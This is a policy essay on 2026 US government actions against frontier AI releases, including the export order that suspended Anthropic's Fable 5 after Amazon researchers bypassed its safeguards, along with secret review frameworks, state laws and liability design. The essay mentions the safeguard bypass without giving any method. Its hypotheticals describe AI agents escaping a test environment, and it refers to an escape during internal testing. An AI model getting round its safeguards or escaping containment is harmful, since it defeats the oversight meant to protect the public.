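Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

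On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. David Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and already known. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

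Neither side was neutral, but Anthropic gave details that others could check. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists eight other models that could produce the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little capability.

The government relaxed the order on 26 June, letting a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, after a 19-day absence. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report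 malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so.

So the government stopped a release and changed how a developer built its safeguards, against the developer's own judgment. But the order had limits that would matter in a more serious case. It covered only access by foreigners, so Anthropic's American staff could legally have kept using the models and training their successors. It shut the models off worldwide only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. A developer that could check might keep serving its American customers under a similar order.

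### Was the order legal?

The Commerce Department probably has a plausible case, but not a strong one. Its Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular export, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein notes that nobody had previously enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

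The main legal question is whether a customer who uses a model has received an export. Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Handing over the model's weights would probably count. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests members thought existing law didn't cover it.

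The government could reply that access can amount to a transfer, because a foreign laboratory could use that access to distil the model into one of its own. The essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreign national as an export.

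The letter's citations also did not match its restrictions well. It relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as China and Russia, but restricted every foreign national. It did not explain which military uses the models made possible. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. Anthropic objected to the order but complied. No court has therefore approved the government's use of this power. The government could use it again, and a developer that challenged it in court might win.

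### Licensing without published criteria

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the upcoming rollout of GPT-5.6. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first such request to an American company before a release. On 26 June OpenAI launched the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July.

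The government had issued no order, so OpenAI could in theory have refused. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. The company said it accepted the limits as the strongest path to a broader release within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic. Both explanations are probably true, since cooperating is the fastest route to a release if the government can otherwise block one.

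The requests are hard to reconcile with the executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no mandatory licensing requirement. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

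The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework around the start of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement over the documents in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

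*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Center for American Progress article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It lists basic facts that remain unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether companies may share their models with other governments.

Because the standard is secret, a developer can't design a model to meet it, and a court can't easily tell whether officials applied it fairly. Conner worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, or give one political party early access. His think tank is on the left, but he concedes that another administration might legitimately have restricted Mythos too. He objects to one official having that power without rules or review.

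The administration's history with Anthropic makes it harder to rule out favouritism. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate the company a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over a contract for classified work. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking capabilities. This does not prove that the order was a punishment, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

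The government's testers may also be losing some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently had officials at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, report to it informally. The article uses the centre's newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Anthropic is drafting one possible standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if eight other models could do the same thing. Officials should be wary of adopting a standard written by the companies it would judge, but even a flawed public standard would give courts and developers criteria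 to argue about.

### A "morally binding" promise

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a four-point safety agreement, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The document concentrates on independent audits and strong internal controls, including monitoring what models can do.

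The commitments are voluntary (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*), although Trump called them "morally binding" and compared them to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

If a signatory cancelled an independent audit to release a model sooner, nobody could fine it for breaking the commitment itself, but it could face consequences under other laws. A state attorney general might argue that the company had misled the public, as California does in its suit over OpenAI's safety claims. From 2028, Illinois could fine the company if it also missed the annual audit that state law requires. The Commerce Department could also send another letter like the one in June.

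Embarrassment alone seems a weak sanction, since OpenAI went ahead with its programme for outside assessors despite complaints that it broke Altman's promise of fuller access.

The commitments could still help, because they give employees and journalists a promise to hold the companies to. If all six companies did commission serious audits, a developer that refused one would also find it harder to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. But the companies that most need outside pressure are the least likely to keep a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

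### Money, elections and state law

Some argue that governments can't bind the largest developers because these companies can defeat or weaken any law they dislike. They have the money to try. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The final act was much weaker than the bill the legislature first passed. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

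But the industry doesn't always win, and it is divided. The Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement almost unanimously. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes Leading the Future.

The elections of November 2026 also went badly for the industry's campaign groups. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that groups favouring AI safety did well and that strong federal legislation had become much more likely, although AI did not seem to decide many races. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas.

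The most immediate change from the elections may be subpoenas, because a committee could demand the secret testing framework without Congress passing a law. A new statute would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The president's officials also still hold the export powers.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would be a more efficient way for the industry to escape state duties. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the attorney general to challenge such laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' AI legislation (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). It also directed White House advisers to seek a federal law that would override state ones. According to MoFo (2025), the administration had delayed and revised the order after many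 members of Congress, including Republicans, objected.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress has given it, can do that. The law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any concrete step. New York and Illinois enacted their laws after Trump signed the order.

A federal statute is therefore the real threat to the state laws. It would not necessarily be bad, since the House and Senate drafts would impose stricter duties than the states do. The risk, as Khan warned, is that state duties would end before federal ones begin.

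### Can a government afford to stop its own suppliers?

The US government relies on frontier developers for military work and economic growth, so it may hesitate to restrain them. The Pentagon took action against Anthropic the day before OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems, which suggests that the Pentagon depends on the industry more than on any one company. Having several developers to choose from makes it easier for officials to punish one.

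Restraining all the largest developers at once would be much harder. Even in Anthropic's case, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. If the next dangerous discovery affected every leading model, suspending them all for 19 days would cut off businesses, hospitals and public agencies that have built the models into their work. The June order is therefore weak evidence about what a government would do in that situation, which is the most important one.

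Developers also know more about their models than officials do. In June, the government acted on a single technique. CAISI later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, better information beforehand might have prevented the shutdown. But the information that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, which is weak evidence against the worry that cloud companies will protect the developers they supply. It also shows that a government doesn't have to rely on what a developer chooses to reveal.

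Another common argument is that law moves more slowly than AI. Legion's suit was a week old when the government lifted the controls, and Protect Democracy waited nearly three months to learn that it would get nothing. Yet the Commerce Department was able to act three days after Anthropic released the models because it skipped the steps that slow agencies down, such as publishing a rule, asking for comments and giving full reasons.

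Congress could combine speed with some protection by letting officials suspend a model for a short, fixed period and requiring a judge to review the evidence before any extension. The Center for American Progress proposes such temporary powers, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, an early attempt to put shutdown powers into law, on 23 July. Anthropic had proposed a blocking power days before the June letter, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted protection against political favouritism.

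### Developers out of reach

Rules that bind every American company would still not cover foreign ones. The US government could order Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, but it has no authority over what Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, does in China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 is one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report, and the company has published the weights of several Kimi models.

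Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This objection is serious when a foreign model has the same abilities, because the restriction then disadvantages American users and barely slows attackers. It is weaker when the American model is well ahead, since keeping a new ability from attackers for even a few months gives software companies time to fix flaws.

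Foreign governments face the same problem with American developers, though the EU can at least restrict what foreign developers sell to Europeans. Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off Fable 5 a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. If Europe succeeds, American export controls will cover less of the market.

Open weights are hard to control even when the developer is American. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at certain points, but that developers lose control once they publish. An order like the one in June would have achieved little if Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, since people could have copied them thousands of times in three days.

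A government would therefore have to act before publication, which raises a constitutional problem. American courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission before someone speaks, and publishing model weights may count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case publishing weights is speech. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. A clear statute limited to specific dangers would stand a better chance than a letter from the Commerce Department.

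### Do heavy rules protect the largest companies?

Some sceptics accept that governments can bind developers but think the rules would mostly hurt smaller ones. Many compliance costs don't grow with company size. If audits, lawyers and reports cost every covered developer $5 million a year, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic, which has revenue at an annual rate of $65 billion. Large companies might therefore welcome rules that keep competitors small, and OpenAI's support for compulsory audits is consistent with that.

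The effect is probably small for training frontier models. A newcomer already needs billions of dollars for computing power, so another $5 million would rarely decide whether it entered the market. Most duties under the state laws begin only at $500 million in revenue. The large companies and their investors have also spent heavily to defeat regulation, which suggests they don't expect it to protect them.

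The argument is stronger for expensive duties. The catastrophe policy Trout proposes would cost $200 million a year, which is 40 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but about 0.3 percent for Anthropic. He would require it only from the leading developers, but a growing company would eventually join that group. A legislature could reduce the problem by scaling duties to a company's size, but a small company with a dangerous model would then face lighter rules than a large company with a safe one.

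Discretion can protect large companies too, even when complying costs nothing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that mainly large companies had seen the White House framework and that open-source developers had largely been left out. A start-up can hire a lawyer to explain a published rule, but it can't prepare for a review when only its competitors know the criteria. By late June, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some in the industry would have preferred to return to Biden-style regulation. They had supported Trump partly to escape it, but its requirements were at least public.

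## Do the three instruments work better together?

A government can use liability, compute rules and audits at the same time. Shavell gives four tests for choosing between liability and regulation, which here includes compute rules and compulsory audits. The tests are knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative costs. For frontier AI, some of them favor liability and others favor regulation.

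Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, except where weapons are concerned, because a developer that expects to pay for harm can act on what it knows without first convincing an official. Liability also works better for ordinary accidents, where developers can pay for the damage, but regulation works better for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed what they can pay.

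Whether victims would sue is harder to judge. Many harms are hard to trace, which favours regulation. But Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone harmed by Manus would find Anthropic by far the easiest target, however little Anthropic had contributed to the harm. Developers could therefore pay too little for untraced harms and too much for some traced ones.

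Regulation is probably cheaper to run than liability, even though a regulator needs staff every year and lawsuits cost little until something goes wrong. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in American injury suits, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. The federal vaccine injury programme, an alternative to suing, delivers about 85 percent. Inspecting every frontier developer is also cheap because there are so few of them.

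### Why both can beat either

*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows formally why neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better than the other. Regulators lack perfect information, and under liability alone, companies that may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay take too little care. The paper concludes that using both is generally better for society.

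Suppose a regulator oversees two developers, X and Y. X runs hundreds of autonomous agents in its tests and Y runs only a few, but the regulator can't see this difference. Each developer expects to pay for half of any harm it causes. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Safeguard | Cost to each developer | Harm avoided at X | Harm avoided at Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better protection of the weights | 10 | 15 | 15 |
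| Constant monitoring of test agents | 20 | 60 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both developers to protect their weights and only X to monitor its agents, which leaves society 50 better off. A regulator working alone has to treat X and Y alike, so its best rule requires both safeguards from both developers. The gain is then only 35, because monitoring at Y wastes 15.

Under strict liability alone, neither developer protects its weights, because doing so would cost 10 and save the developer only 7.5. X does monitor its agents, because that costs 20 and saves it 30, so the gain is 40. With both tools, the regulator requires developers to protect their weights and lets them decide whether to monitor their agents, which raises the gain to the full 50.

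### Combinations that reinforce each other

Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, distinguishes a "detection layer" from a "consequence layer". Audits and disclosure show whether a developer has met its obligations, and liability determines what happens if it hasn't. In Khan's words, "Detection without a defined consequence does not bind". Compute governance can do both, since cloud records reveal large training runs and a government can withhold chips.

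A compute threshold can also decide who is strictly liable, as it does in the ARCH Act. Developers then know before training which rule applies to them, but those near the threshold have a reason to stay just below it. Cloud records could prove the size of a training run if the developer denied it, and might help victims trace an attack by agents running on rented chips.

Audit records can become evidence in court. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) argues that transparency would help plaintiffs see a developer's design choices and help courts learn what careful companies do. Suppose an auditor warns in March that a test environment has an open route to the internet, the developer ignores the warning, and its agents escape in July. In a negligence case, the report would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. It could also support punitive damages, because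 ignoring a known risk can be reckless. Under strict liability, the victim wouldn't need the warning but might still need the auditor's records to show whose agents caused the damage.

A developer that expects to see an audit report in court will want the auditor to examine less and write more cautiously. American aviation law handles a similar problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash from damages suits, while allowing its investigators' factual findings as evidence. Congress could treat AI audits the same way, although victims then couldn't use the auditor's opinion on whether the company had been careless as evidence.

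Insurers could require an audit before they sell cover. At the premiums Trout reported, a $2 billion catastrophe policy would cost between $120 million and $200 million a year. If a good audit moved a developer from the top of that range to the bottom, the developer would save $80 million a year, many times the cost of a moderate audit. The insurer could also choose the auditor, which would make the auditor less dependent on the developer. But an insurer can't lose more than the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to care whether a flaw could cause $2 billion of damage or $16 trillion. Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer that nobody can sue has little reason to buy liability cover.

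Haykel also discusses compensation funds that pay victims without proof of fault. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for AI could pay a hospital while investigators were still working out whose model had attacked it. Recovering the money from the developer afterwards would preserve some of its incentive to take care.

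### Compliance in return for immunity

Some proposals trade one instrument for another by offering a safe harbour, which protects developers that meet certain conditions from some or all lawsuits.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), offered developers a very broad exemption from liability. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would be liable for the harms the bill covered only if it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill covered harm that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

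The immunity therefore began at almost the same level of harm as strict liability does under the ARCH Act. A developer could be immune if its carelessness killed 100 people but liable if it killed 99.

Developers would have given up little in return. The protocol had to state whether the company used outside evaluators, but the bill didn't require the company to use any. The company had to follow the protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so it could arguably have abandoned the protocol afterwards and stayed immune.

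OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Weil calling the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the safe harbour. According to a Transformer article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said it had backed the bill for other reasons and that people had mistaken its silence on liability for approval.

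OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June went further, stating that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". Khan calls this a stance rather than a standard, because the blueprint doesn't specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether compliance would be a complete defence or only evidence of care. The blueprint also leaves room for partial safe harbours. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI prefers preventing harm to relying mainly on accountability afterwards.

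SB 3444 stalled without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. The Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May after it missed a deadline. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which includes annual audits.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* is narrower. It would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, use them to serve clients. It would not protect reckless developers. Developers would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that shape its behaviour, and explain its known weaknesses to professionals. They would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure.

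In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator says the bill creates predictable standards without "blanket immunity". A patient harmed by a model's bad advice could still sue the doctor who relied on it. But the developer's immunity doesn't depend on who is suing. If a bridge collapsed because an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation, injured passers-by apparently couldn't sue the developer either, though they never agreed to the risk. FYI's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

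Ball's proposal would require much more of developers. A government commission would license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could bring a tort claim against them over harm caused by users misusing their models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its regulator expelled it for breaking the rules.

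The immunity wouldn't cover a developer's own use of its models, so victims of an escape during internal testing, as in the Hugging Face breach, could still sue. If the commission found a private regulator negligent, it could revoke that regulator's licence, and every developer the regulator had certified would lose immunity. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. It might work, but a commission could hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

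### What the trade gains and loses

The case for immunity rests partly on candour. Haykel accepts that immunity could in principle make companies more willing to let auditors in.

Ball puts more weight on certainty. He expects that without a safe harbour, judges and juries with no expertise in AI will write the first real safety standards, in whichever cases reach them. He also compares AI to the telephone network. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks a developer can't pay for every misuse of intelligence, just as a phone company can't pay for every misuse of speech. The comparison is imperfect, because a phone company only carries the fraudster's words, while a model may write them and its developer can train it to refuse.

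The main objection is that meeting a minimum standard can come to protect developers from liability. Suppose the regulator in the worked example gives immunity to any developer that protects its weights. X no longer expects to pay for harm, so it stops monitoring its agents. The gain falls from 50 to 10, which is worse than either tool achieved alone. The regulator could raise the gain to 35 by requiring every developer to monitor its agents. It could restore the full 50 only if immunity made developers so candid that it could tell X from Y and require monitoring from X alone.

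The trade therefore depends on auditors learning nearly everything that matters, and they are far from doing so now. Haykel warns that private regulators may compete for customers by being lenient. The most careless developers could also stay out of a voluntary scheme.

A weaker form of protection would avoid some of these problems. Courts could treat certification as evidence of reasonable care, as American negligence law usually treats compliance with safety rules. Ball considers a somewhat stronger version, in which courts would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. He also suggests limiting full immunity to smaller harms, such as those below $500 million, which would reverse SB 3444's priorities.

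Haykel's alternatives include a cap on damages and immunity only from lawsuits by customers who have a contract with the developer. The second addresses the externality problem better, because third parties could still sue.

### When all three share a trigger

Combining instruments helps much less if they all miss the same companies. Suppose a start-up trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model can break into power companies' networks unaided. The start-up spends $600 million a year on research and has never trained anything larger. Its country has adopted all three instruments but applies each only above 10²⁶ FLOP.

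The start-up then doesn't have to report its training run or let an auditor in, and victims of a blackout would have to prove negligence or a defect. The table compares this with a system in which each duty has its own trigger.

| Duty | Applies with a shared trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP? | Possible separate trigger | Applies with the separate trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the training run | No | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
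| Let a regulator test the model's capabilities | No | Any reported run | Yes |
| Undergo a full company audit | No | $1 billion a year in research spending, or a dangerous test result | Yes, if the test reveals the hacking ability |
| Pay for harm regardless of care | No | 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whatever the model's size | Yes, if the harm is that large |
| Pay for harm caused by negligence or a defect | Yes | None needed | Yes |

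If three separate triggers each missed one dangerous model in five, and the misses were unrelated, only one dangerous model in 125 would escape all three. With a shared trigger, one in five would. Real misses would overlap more than unrelated ones. In the table, for example, a company that concealed its training run would also avoid the capability test. Separate triggers are still harder to evade than a shared one, because a developer can't escape every duty just by using 10 percent less compute.

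SB 3444 covered models trained with either more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of compute. Training the start-up's model on H100 chips at 40 percent of their top speed would take about 62.5 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $125 million, so the bill would have covered it. But coverage under SB 3444 brought immunity, so the broader trigger would have protected the start-up from claims by the blackout's victims. A broad trigger makes it harder for dangerous companies to escape a duty, but it can also give them a safe harbour they shouldn't have when coverage brings immunity.

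Even with separate triggers, strict liability would not be very effective against this start-up if it couldn't pay for the blackout damage. The report and the capability test matter more, because they could reveal the danger in time to prevent the attack.
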